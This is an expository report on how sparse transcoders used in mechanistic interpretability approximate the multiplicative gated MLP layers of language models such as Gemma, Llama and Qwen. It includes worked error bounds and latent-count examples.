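# Approximating gated and multiplicative MLP layers with sparse ReLU transcoders

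## Gated MLP layers and the sparse layers that replace them

Language models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. In most current models the MLP layers are gated, meaning each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, often replace such a layer with a transcoder. This is a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time and each unit depends on a single weighted sum. The transcoder is easier to analyse, but it only approximates the original layer and has no direct counterpart to the multiplication.

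### From the residual stream to a gated neuron

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector has 2,560 entries in Gemma 3 4B, one of the models examined in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers can therefore ask how much each layer contributed.

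The input to an MLP layer is the residual stream vector after normalisation, usually by RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The MLP's output therefore depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length. The Qwen 3 models normalise only before each layer, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), while Gemma 4 normalises both before and after, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). In the formulas below, x is the vector after the first normalisation.

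The original transformer used a plain MLP with one nonlinearity. Leaving out constant terms, it computes

MLP(x) = W_out ReLU(W_in x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Each row of W_in defines one hidden unit, or neuron. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of x, and its activation is that sum if positive and zero otherwise. The neuron adds the matching column of W_out, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream.

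A gated MLP has a third weight matrix:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. Each gated neuron has two weighted sums, a gate value g and an up value u, and its activation is a = σ(g)u. SwiGLU uses SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) for σ, and GeGLU uses GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both functions are close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large and positive.

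Removing σ leaves a bilinear layer, in which each neuron computes exactly g times u:

MLP(x) = W_down(W_gate x ⊙ W_up x).

For example, when g = 2 and u = 2, SiLU(g) is about 1.76, so the SwiGLU neuron's activation is about 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, while the bilinear neuron's is 4. If g falls to −2 and u stays at 2, the SwiGLU activation is only about −0.48 because the gate has nearly closed, while the bilinear activation is −4. If g and u instead both double from 2 to 4, the SwiGLU activation rises more than fourfold, from 3.52 to about 15.7, whereas a plain ReLU neuron's activation would only double. Normalisation stops x from doubling in overall size, but g and u can still grow together when x turns towards both of the directions they measure.

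### Why models adopted the gate

Researchers adopted gated MLP layers in language models through trial and error. Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016, with a sigmoid as the gate's nonlinearity, and also suggested removing the nonlinearity. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tried several versions in the MLP layers of T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, and trained each to fill in missing spans of text. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to match the parameter count and computation of the ungated layer. He compared the models by their log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

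| Hidden layer | Activation of one unit | Held-out log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU(g) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(g) | 1.679 |
| Swish (SiLU) | SiLU(g) | 1.683 |
| GLU | sigmoid(g) · u | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g · u | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g) · u | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | SiLU(g) · u | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g) · u | 1.633 |

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function without adding a gate did not improve results. Multiplying by a second weighted sum helped in every version, and the bilinear layer, which has no other nonlinearity, achieved about two thirds of GeGLU's improvement over ReLU. Shazeer did only one full-length training run for each version, but scores varied by 0.01 or less in shorter repeated runs, much less than the gap between the ReLU layer and the best gated ones. Shazeer offered no explanation for the result.

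Narang and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Their plain model finished training with a loss of 1.865, compared with 1.807 for GeGLU, 1.806 for SwiGLU and 1.816 for the bilinear version. The bilinear version, which uses the product without an activation function, again achieved most of the improvement.

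Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained models of 1.2 billion parameters under one fixed recipe and scored them on twelve downstream tasks. GeGLU averaged 48.3 per cent, the same as the SwiGLU baseline. An ungated layer that squares the output of a ReLU averaged 48.8 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gating therefore showed no advantage over this ungated layer at that scale, though the test used a single run of each alternative.

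*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial theory of why gating helps where it does. It analyses two-layer networks in a regime where training behaves almost linearly and the speed of gradient descent depends on a condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that compares training examples. For n random inputs of dimension d, a ReLU network's condition number grows as n/d and its gated counterpart's as n/d², so the gated network trains faster. In experiments that included GPT-2, gating made little difference to the gap between training and test loss. On this account, the gate mainly helps optimisation, but the trained network still contains many products that any explanation of it has to account for.

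The gated layer is now standard. All thirteen models in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study have one. Gemma 2, 3 and 4 use GeGLU, while Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 use SwiGLU. Two of the thirteen are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small gated MLPs and sends every token through a few of them. The design has spread partly through copying. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, counted 47 language-model architectures in the Hugging Face transformers library whose code borrows at least one core block from Llama. Not all of those blocks are MLPs, so the count is a rough guide to the reach of Llama's design and doesn't measure how many architectures use gated layers.

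### The transcoder

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An earlier remedy, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are often easier to interpret than neurons. But a sparse autoencoder describes only the activations at one point in the network, and doesn't explain how the MLP between two such points turns its input into its output.

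An experiment on a single input cannot show how an MLP connects two directions in general, because the MLP's response to a change depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Suppose one direction before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and an experiment on one sentence shows that it helps to activate some direction after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have done the same, or whether the later direction is inactive in other sentences where the Polish-surname direction is active. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted connections that hold for every input, so they replaced the MLP.

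Their transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. A latent has an encoder direction (a row of W_enc), a threshold that its entry in b_enc sets, and a decoder direction (a column of W_dec). In form this is just a plain ReLU MLP. It differs in width and in training. Training minimises

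‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the squared error of the prediction and the second is the sum of the latents' activations, weighted by a constant λ. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the prediction worse.

The second term reduces the number of active latents, but as a side effect it also shrinks every activation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains how two other activation rules separate the number of active latents from the size of their activations. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned positive threshold θ, passes any value above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. TopK keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. If four latents have weighted sums, including bias, of −2, 0.4, 1.5 and 3, ReLU outputs 0, 0.4, 1.5 and 3. JumpReLU with θ = 1 outputs 0, 0, 1.5 and 3, and TopK with K = 1 outputs 0, 0, 0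 and 3. TopK's effective threshold varies by token because it depends on how strongly the other latents respond.

All these rules appear in published transcoders, and descriptions of the same set sometimes differ. Gemma Scope 2, Google's open collection for Gemma 3, uses JumpReLU, and a widely used set for Llama 3.1 8B uses TopK. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a set for Qwen 3, with 163,840 latents per layer, as ReLU transcoders, while Shabalin and Piotrowski list the same set as JumpReLU. The difference matters little here because under every rule a latent outputs either zero or a linear function of x. In this report, "ReLU transcoder" refers to the whole family.

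Some transcoders add a skip connection, a learned matrix W_skip that maps x directly to the output. It can represent the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the latents don't have to. McDougall and colleagues released their transcoders both with and without one.

Three metrics measure how sparse and accurate a transcoder is. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the MLP's true output, so 0 is a perfect copy and 1 is no better than always predicting the average output. KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the transcoder's output replaces the MLP's. One Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 47, while the MLP it replaces has 10,240 neurons.

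### Why circuit analysis wants this form

Circuit analysis tries to trace a model's behaviour through a chain of internal parts, each acting on the next. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the links in that chain become simple. Suppose latent i in an early layer has activation z_i and decoder direction d_i. It adds the vector z_i d_i to the residual stream. A latent j in a later layer takes a weighted sum of that stream with its encoder direction e_j. The direct contribution of i to j is therefore

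z_i (d_i · e_j).

The first factor depends on the text, but the second is a fixed number computed from the weights alone. If d_i · e_j is 0.5, an activation of 3 contributes 1.5 to latent j's sum, whatever else the sentence contains.

The same arithmetic works with the vectors that represent individual tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues computed which tokens in the vocabulary would most activate one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, without looking at any example texts. The top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent responds to Polish and similar surnames.

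The linearity holds only if attention and normalisation stay fixed. Attention determines how much information flows from each position to each other position, and it depends on the input. RMSNorm divides by a number that changes with the whole vector. In practice, researchers record the attention pattern and this number from a normal run of the model and reuse them. Barez and colleagues point out that the resulting circuit takes the attention pattern as given rather than explaining it, and that the recorded normalisation can mislead when an intervention would have changed it.

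A transcoder still contains a nonlinearity, but Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, argue that it is more acceptable than the MLP's own because sparsity makes the individual latents interpretable. Contributions to a latent add up, and the ReLU passes the sum only if it is positive. Longer chains of latents are not linear from end to end, because an inactive latent blocks the contributions that reach it from upstream.

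A gated neuron has no such fixed links. If an earlier part of the model raises g by 1 in a bilinear neuron, the activation changes by u, so it rises by 2 if u is 2, stays the same if u is 0 and falls by 2 if u is −2. The strength and even the sign of the connection depend on how the rest of the input affects u. SwiGLU and GeGLU neurons behave similarly when the gate is well open.

The early evidence for transcoders came from models whose MLPs have no gate. Dunefsky and colleagues tested theirs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and Ge and colleagues used GPT-2 small. In these models, a transcoder replaces a layer of thresholded weighted sums with a wider layer of the same general kind. In Gemma, Llama or Qwen, it has to approximate a product instead. If one token has g = 2 and u = 2 and another has g = 4 and u = 0, a latent that responds to g + u gets a sum of 4 on both and cannot distinguish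 them, but the SwiGLU neuron's activation is 3.52 on the first and 0 on the second. Other latents can respond to other combinations of g and u, and the decoder can add their outputs together. The remaining questions are how closely such a sum can approximate a product, how many latents that takes, and whether trained transcoders do anything similar.

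## How many ReLU latents it takes to copy a product

A transcoder with enough latents can match an MLP layer to any desired accuracy. Universal approximation theorems guarantee this for any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs, and an MLP layer qualifies because σ is continuous and normalisation limits the length of x. But Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, points out that the classical theorems do not determine how large a network must be for a given accuracy. They also don't limit how many latents are active at once or show that training will find a good copy.

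*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia et al., 2026) proves that a very broad family of networks is universal exactly when it contains a nonlinearity that is not affine (a linear function plus a constant). It concludes that approximation power is a baseline that does not distinguish one architecture from another. For a transcoder, it is more useful to ask how many latents each product requires and how much it adds to L0.

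The simplest target is the activation gu of a bilinear neuron. A SwiGLU neuron computes nearly the same product when g exceeds 3, because SiLU(g) is then within 5 per cent of g. A latent can respond to any weighted combination of g and u, and the number of latents needed to copy the product depends on whether g and u take a range of values or are only on or off. Formulas and numbers below that have no cited source are worked illustrations, not published results.

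### Products with an on/off value

If both values are either 0 or 1, one latent copies their product exactly:

ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) = b₁b₂.

The sum inside the ReLU is 1 when both values are on, 0 when one is on and −1 when neither is. A latent for the phrase "social security" could work this way, with one value that is on when the previous word is "social" and another that is on when the current word is "security".

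In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from this identity and ask how many ReLU neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among m on/off features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons, but far fewer are enough if only a few features are on at a time. Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives the AND of that pair. Other active features interfere, but averaging keeps the resulting error below a chosen limit. The number of neurons then grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. If the features are overlapping directions in a smaller space, the number grows faster, but still more slowly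 than m. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this literature, notes that the required width depends on how the input encodes the features, how sparse they are and whether later layers must compute with the results.

Sharing neurons this way is a poor fit for a transcoder. It uses fewer neurons, but it spreads each AND over many neurons that are active together, and each neuron responds to many unrelated pairs. A transcoder has plenty of latents and needs only a few to be active, each with a clear meaning, so one latent per pair suits it better.

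A single latent is still exact if one value, b, is on or off and the other, v, can be anything between 0 and a bound B:

ReLU(v − B(1 − b)) = vb.

When b is 1, the subtracted term is zero and the latent outputs v. When b is 0, the latent subtracts B, which is at least as large as v, and outputs 0. For example, with B = 5 and v = 3, the latent outputs 3 when b is 1 and 0 when b is 0.

The bound B should be at least as large as v can get, but not much larger. If v reaches 7 while B is 5, the latent outputs 2 even with the switch off. If B is far too large, a switch value slightly below 1 makes the output much too small. At b = 0.9 and v = 3, the true product is 2.7, and the latent outputs 2.5 with B = 5 but 0 with B = 50. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) uses two ReLUs to switch a quantity that can be negative or positive, as up values can.

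This case covers any gated neuron whose gate acts as a switch. Suppose g is always either strongly negative or close to 3. The SwiGLU activation is then about 0 or about 2.86u, and one latent can copy it for every u from 0 up to a bound. Copying the product takes many latents only when the gate also varies while open.

### One latent for two graded values

When g and u are both graded, no finite number of latents copies their product exactly. A sum of ReLU latents is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at creases. Along the line where g and u both equal t, the product is t², which curves everywhere, so no straight piece can match it over any interval.

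A single latent can copy the plane that touches the product at one point. At the point (c, c) this tangent plane is c(g + u) − c², and its error has a simple form:

gu − [c(g + u) − c²] = (g − c)(u − c).

With c = 2, the latent is ReLU(2(g + u) − 4).

| g | u | True product | Latent's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
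| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where the latent is active, it equals the product when g or u is 2, because one factor of the error is then zero. It is too low when both values are well above 2. At (0, 0) the plane gives −4, which the ReLU corrects to 0.

The row with g = 0 and u = 4 is a false positive. The neuron outputs zero, but the latent is as active as it is at (2, 2) because its activation depends only on g + u. The texts that activate this latent will therefore include some that satisfy both conditions moderately and others that satisfy only one strongly.

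The latents that are exact for on/off values are also tangent planes. ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) is tangent to the product b₁b₂ at (1, 1), so its error is (b₁ − 1)(b₂ − 1) wherever the latent is active. That error is 0 if either value is 1. If both are 0, the ReLU turns −1 into 0, which is the correct product.

The formula also holds for tangent points where the two values differ. At (g₀, u₀), the tangent plane is u₀g + g₀u − g₀u₀ and the error is (g − g₀)(u − u₀). Ploussard, Usis and colleagues (2026) derive this error in *When MILP Beats QP*, an optimisation paper that replaces products with flat pieces so that software for linear problems can handle them.

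Shabalin and Piotrowski arrive at the same plane by taking the gradient of a gated neuron's activation. They show that when the gate is well open, this gradient is about u times the gate direction plus g times the up direction. Where g and u are positive and similar in size, it points along the sum of the two directions, which is also the encoder direction of the tangent latent at (c, c). A single latent that copies a strongly active neuron should therefore have an encoder close to that sum.

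### Adding latents to reduce the error

More latents can make the copy as accurate as required. A convenient way to arrange them starts from the identity

gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²].

Each square depends on a single weighted sum, which a latent can compute directly, so the problem reduces to copying two one-dimensional curves with straight pieces. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) builds products from ReLUs this way. Yarotsky instead uses the squares of x + y, x and y, which requires three curves. The sum and difference of the gate and up directions are also eigenvectors in the analysis of bilinear layers if the two directions have equal length.

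Let p = (g + u)/2 and q = (g − u)/2, so that gu = p² − q². If g and u lie between −1 and 1, so do p and q. We divide the range of p into N equal pieces and approximate p² on each piece by the straight line joining its endpoints on the curve. On a piece of width h, the line lies above the curve by at most h²/4. Here h is 2/N, so the largest error is 1/N². The same limit holds for q², and since both approximations err upwards, their difference is also off by at most 1/N². Each square needs N latents, so the product needs 2N.

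The last column below assumes that g and u are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Pieces per square | Latents per product | Largest error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0625 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |

The first row corresponds to the formula (|g + u| − |g − u|)/2, which takes the smaller of |g| and |u| and gives it the sign of the product. It needs only four latents and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. Ploussard and colleagues prove that the average error over the square is a third of the maximum.

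Making the error 100 times smaller takes ten times as many latents. Yarotsky proves that no arrangement of the latents avoids this, since a network with one hidden layer needs at least about 1/√ε ReLUs to keep its error below ε on any smooth function that isn't linear. With more layers, the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of 1/ε, because each extra layer can fold its input in half and double the number of straight pieces. Six folds give 64 pieces. A transcoder has only one hidden layer, so it can't fold its input this way, and Nagler notes that a single layer needs one ReLU for each bend.

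Copying a product takes more ReLU latents as the allowed error shrinks because ReLU is piecewise linear. For networks with a nonlinearity that is not piecewise linear, Kratsios and colleagues find that the number of units needed for x² does not grow as the allowed error shrinks. Two latents that squared their inputs would copy a product exactly, with one computing p² and the other q².

All these error limits assume a known range, and the error grows with the size of that range. Spreading 20 latents over values of g and u from −4 to 4, instead of −1 to 1, raises the maximum error from 0.01 to 0.16. Outside its intended range, the copy continues in a straight line while the product curves away. For example, the 20-latent copy for values between −1 and 1 gives 2.8 at g = u = 2, where the product is 4. Choosing a range for real neurons is difficult because, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found, a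 neuron's activations are sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails in both directions. Most tokens barely affect the neuron, while a few produce very large activations, and bends placed to capture those rare large values are of little use for the common small ones.

The copy also matches the product's derivatives less accurately than its values. If the error is (g − g₀)(u − u₀), its derivative with respect to g is u − u₀. In the 20-latent copy, this derivative can reach 0.2, 20 times the largest error in the output. Circuit analysis relies on such derivatives to measure how one part of a model affects another. A transcoder can therefore approximate an MLP's output well but misrepresent how that output depends on earlier parts of the model.

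### The cost in active latents

Only some published transcoders have room for 20 latents per neuron. Based on the widths that Shabalin and Piotrowski list, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has about 26 latents per neuron, but the one for Gemma 3 27B has about 12, and the two for Llama 3.1 8B have about 2 and 9. Transcoders also limit how many latents can be active at once.

To keep that number low, each square can use five latents that switch on at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, together with five mirror images for negative values. For p between 0 and 1, the copy is

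p² ≈ 0.2 ReLU(p) + 0.4[ReLU(p − 0.2) + ReLU(p − 0.4) + ReLU(p − 0.6) + ReLU(p − 0.8)].

A ReLU latent that has switched on stays on as p rises, so the active latents pile up.

| g | u | p | q | Active latents | Copy | True product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

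At g = 1 and u = 0, three latents add 0.26 and another three subtract 0.26, so their combined output is zero. They would appear in a circuit as six separate parts, and a researcher would have to notice that their effects cancel. This arrangement has at most six latents active at once, and an average of 4.4 if g and u are independent and uniformly distributed over their range.

The open transcoders in Shabalin and Piotrowski's study have L0 values between 7 and 154. At six latents per product, the Gemma 3 4B transcoder with an L0 of 47 could copy fewer than eight products. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because a transcoder only has to copy the layer's total output and can ignore the many neurons that are near zero on a given token. A latent can also serve more than one neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a small trained network that outputs the absolute values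 of sparse signed inputs. Separate circuits would use two ReLUs for each input, but the trained network shares its neurons among the inputs. However, a sparsity penalty applies to every active latent, including those whose outputs cancel, so it should push training towards a single tangent latent with visible errors rather than an accurate group of 20.

### How TopK could use one latent at a time

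TopK, which keeps only the K largest latents on each token, offers a way around the pile-up. The square of any number t satisfies

t² = max over c of (2ct − c²),

because t² − (2ct − c²) = (t − c)², which is never negative and is zero when c = t. For a fixed c, the expression 2ct − c² is the line that touches the curve at c. It is also what a latent computes if its encoder weight on t is 2c and its bias is −c².

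Suppose eleven such latents, with c = −1, −0.8, ..., 1, all have the same decoder direction. On a token with t = 0.65, the latents for c = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the values 0.36, 0.42 and 0.40. Setting K = 1 keeps only the largest value, 0.42, which is very close to the true square of 0.4225. The latent whose c is nearest to t always has the largest value. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the general geometric fact that the largest of several linear functions can divide space into Voronoi cells, each of which contains the points nearest to one centre.

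The largest error is 0.01, the same as with ten ReLU latents for this square, but here only one latent in the family is active at a time. With ReLU or JumpReLU, one latent turning on cannot turn another off, because each latent depends only on its own threshold.

Copying a product takes two families of latents, because the largest of several linear functions is always convex (bowl-shaped), whereas gu curves upward along one diagonal and downward along the other. One family can copy p² and write along the neuron's output direction, while the other copies q² and writes in the opposite direction. *Maxout Networks* (2013) proves more generally that the difference between two units, each outputting the largest of many linear functions, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set.

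A maxout network takes the maximum within each family separately. A TopK transcoder instead keeps the K largest of all its latents, so the scheme works only if exactly one member of each family is among those K. If K latents from outside a family are larger than all its members, the transcoder leaves out that family's square. If the other latents are small, the transcoder keeps a second member of the same family and counts the square almost twice. For example, with K = 2 and g = u = 1, the two largest latents both belong to the family for p². Their values are 1 and 0.96, so the transcoder outputs 1.96 instead of 1.

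Wider spacing between the values of c would help keep the second-strongest latent in each family out of the top K, but it would make the copy less accurate. At any spacing, the two nearest latents tie when t falls midway between two values of c. With a K of about 50 and thousands of neurons to copy, it is unlikely that every family would have exactly one latent selected on every token. A trained transcoder that did use such families would contain groups of latents with parallel encoders, a common decoder direction and different thresholds, so researchers could look for them in the weights.

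### Separating the linear part from the interaction

Part of a product needs no latents at all. Write g as its mean ḡ plus a deviation δg, and u as its mean ū plus a deviation δu. Then

gu = ḡū + (ū δg + ḡ δu) + δg δu.

The first term is a constant, which an output bias can supply. The terms in brackets are linear in x, so a skip connection can copy them exactly, although this doesn't show how much a skip connection helps on real models. Only the interaction δg δu requires latents. Ploussard and colleagues use a similar split to extend their results to other ranges, but they measure deviations from each variable's lower bound instead of its mean.

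The constant and linear terms together form the tangent plane to the product at (ḡ, ū). A skip connection therefore behaves like a tangent latent that is always on, and its error is again the product of two deviations, (g − ḡ)(u − ū).

If g and u are independent, the linear part and the interaction are uncorrelated and their variances add up. With standard deviations s_g and s_u, the variance of the product is

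ū²s_g² + ḡ²s_u² + s_g²s_u²,

and the interaction's share of it is

1 / (1 + ḡ²/s_g² + ū²/s_u²).

This share is also the FVU of the best linear copy. It depends on the size of each factor's mean relative to its standard deviation. The following examples set both standard deviations to 1.

| Mean gate | Mean up | Variance of linear part | Variance of interaction | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
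| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10% |

When the gate has mean 2 and the up value u has mean 0, the neuron mostly computes 2u, so a linear map leaves only a fifth of the variance unexplained. When both means are 0, the product has no linear part, so a linear map explains none of the variance.

In a real model, g and u are unlikely to be fully independent because they depend on the same x. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's gate and up directions are approximately orthogonal. This would make g and u nearly uncorrelated if the inputs varied equally in every direction, but a model's activations generally don't. A moderate correlation changes the result only slightly. If g and u are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the share for a mean gate of 2 and a mean up value of 0 rises from 20 to 24 per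 cent.

For a SwiGLU or GeGLU neuron, σ(g) replaces g in the formula. The term that multiplies ū by the deviation in σ(g) is then no longer linear in x, but it still depends only on g, so latents that read only the gate direction can copy it.

A large interaction does not always need many latents. Suppose σ(g) is 0 on 90 per cent of tokens and 3 on the rest, and u is independent of it with a mean of 0. The mean of σ(g) is 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.9, so the interaction makes up 90 per cent of the product's variance and a skip connection captures very little of it. But because this gate only switches between two values, two latents, one for each sign of u, can copy the neuron exactly as long as u has a known bound.

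## Why the sign of the up value calls for a second latent

In a SwiGLU or GeGLU neuron, the nonlinearity σ acts on the gate value g but not on the up value u. When the gate is open, the activation σ(g)u takes the sign of u, so the neuron either adds its output direction d to the residual stream or subtracts it. A latent's activation is never negative, so a latent with decoder +d can only add d, and a second latent with decoder −d is needed to subtract it.

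If a neuron's strong activations are positive and negative equally often and similar in size, a single latent that copies the positive ones perfectly still misses about half of the neuron's squared output. A skip connection could supply the missing sign, but it is linear, so it would keep contributing to the output when the gate is closed. Alternatively, a latent could compute u plus a large constant, which the output bias would then subtract, but that latent would be active on almost every token.

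### Two latents with opposite decoders

Suppose the gate is well open, so that σ(g) is close to g and the activation is close to gu. If u is positive, the tangent latent from the previous section, ReLU(c(g + u) − c²), copies the product near g = u = c. If u is negative, the activation is −g|u|. Here g|u| is again a product of two positive numbers, so the same formula works with −u in place of u, and the minus sign in front moves into the decoder. Together the two latents give

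σ(g)u ≈ ReLU(c(g + u) − c²) − ReLU(c(g − u) − c²).

The first latent reads gate plus up and has decoder +d. The second reads gate minus up and has decoder −d.

The gradient of the activation, which gave up plus gate for positive values of g and u, gives the other direction when u is negative. Writing w_gate and w_up for the neuron's two input weight vectors, the gradient is

σ′(g)u w_gate + σ(g) w_up.

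For SwiGLU at g = 3 and u = −3, the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the MLP input is −3.26 w_gate + 2.86 w_up, which is nearly parallel to up minus gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski call up plus gate and up minus gate the neuron's positive and negative effective encoders. The second latent's encoder is gate minus up, the reverse of the negative effective encoder, because the latent must become more active as the neuron's activation becomes more negative. Reversing both the encoder and the decoder leaves the latent's contribution to the Jacobian unchanged.

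Sparse autoencoders also learn pairs of latents with opposite decoders, for a simpler reason. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that many concepts lie on a two-way axis, such as positive and negative sentiment, and that non-negative activations split each axis into two latents. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this doubles the latents used per axis. *AbsTopK* instead keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, positive or negative, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that the opposite pairs then disappear.

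A gated neuron would still need two latents if latents could be signed, because its latents measure different quantities, g + u and g − u. On a two-way axis, one signed latent could replace the pair, since both latents measure the same quantity, one when it is positive and the other when it is negative. For the gated neuron, a signed latent for g + u would be strongly negative when g and u are both −3, but the SwiGLU neuron's activation there is only 0.43.

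Giving every neuron a pair of latents would use 20,480 of the roughly 262,000 latents in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder. In the narrower of the two Llama 3.1 8B transcoders, it would use 28,672 of 32,768. The pairs would add less to L0 than to the number of latents used, because both latents in a pair are active together only when g exceeds c + |u|.

### The four sign combinations

The table compares a SwiGLU neuron, the pair of latents with c = 2, and the pure product that a bilinear neuron computes.

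| g | u | SwiGLU | Pair of latents | Pure product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.57 | −8 | −9 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 | 0 | −9 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.43 | 0 | 9 |

The pure product is large in all four rows, so a bilinear neuron needs at least four latents, one for each combination of signs. The SwiGLU gate brings the output close to zero in the two rows with negative g. That leaves two strong cases, one for each sign of the up value, and each needs its own latent.

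The second latent also corrects one of the false positives that a single latent produces. At g = 4 and u = 0, the first latent outputs 4 although the neuron outputs 0. The second latent also outputs 4, but with the opposite decoder, so the two cancel. Whenever both are active, the pair's output is 2cu, or 4u in this example, which equals the product gu when g = 4. When g is larger, the pair's output is too small in magnitude. For example, at g = 6 and u = 1, the pair outputs 4 while the neuron outputs 5.99.

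A large u with a closed gate causes a different error. At g = −1 and u = 5, the first latent computes 2(−1 + 5) − 4 = 4, while the neuron's activation is −1.34, so the copy has the wrong sign. This happens because the latent depends only on the sum g + u, and a large u outweighs a negative g. A latent tangent to the product at g = 2 and u = 5 computes 5g + 2u − 10, which gives the gate more weight. Its value on this input is −5, so it stays off. But it also stays off at g = 1 and u = 2, where the neuron's activation is 1.46.

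### What passes through a closed gate

The pair outputs exactly zero when g = −3 and u = 3, but the neuron does not. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that SiLU and GELU are negative for every negative input. As the input decreases from zero, both fall to a minimum and then rise back towards zero. SiLU's minimum is about −0.28, near g = −1.28, and GELU's is about −0.17, near g = −0.75. GELU closes the gate more completely, since at g = −3 it is about −0.004, compared with −0.14 for SiLU.

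A closed gate therefore lets through a small output whose sign is opposite to u's. If u is 5, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is about −1.4 when g is −1.28 and about 5 when g is 1.28. Both functions satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so for positive g, the magnitude of σ(−g) equals the amount by which σ(g) falls short of g. That is why 0.43 is both the neuron's output in the last row of the table and the gap between 8.57 and 9 in the first.

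SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28, where its slope is zero. Near this minimum, the activation is about −0.28u, and small changes in g barely affect it. To reproduce this output, the transcoder would need additional latents that respond mainly to u and switch off when the gate opens.

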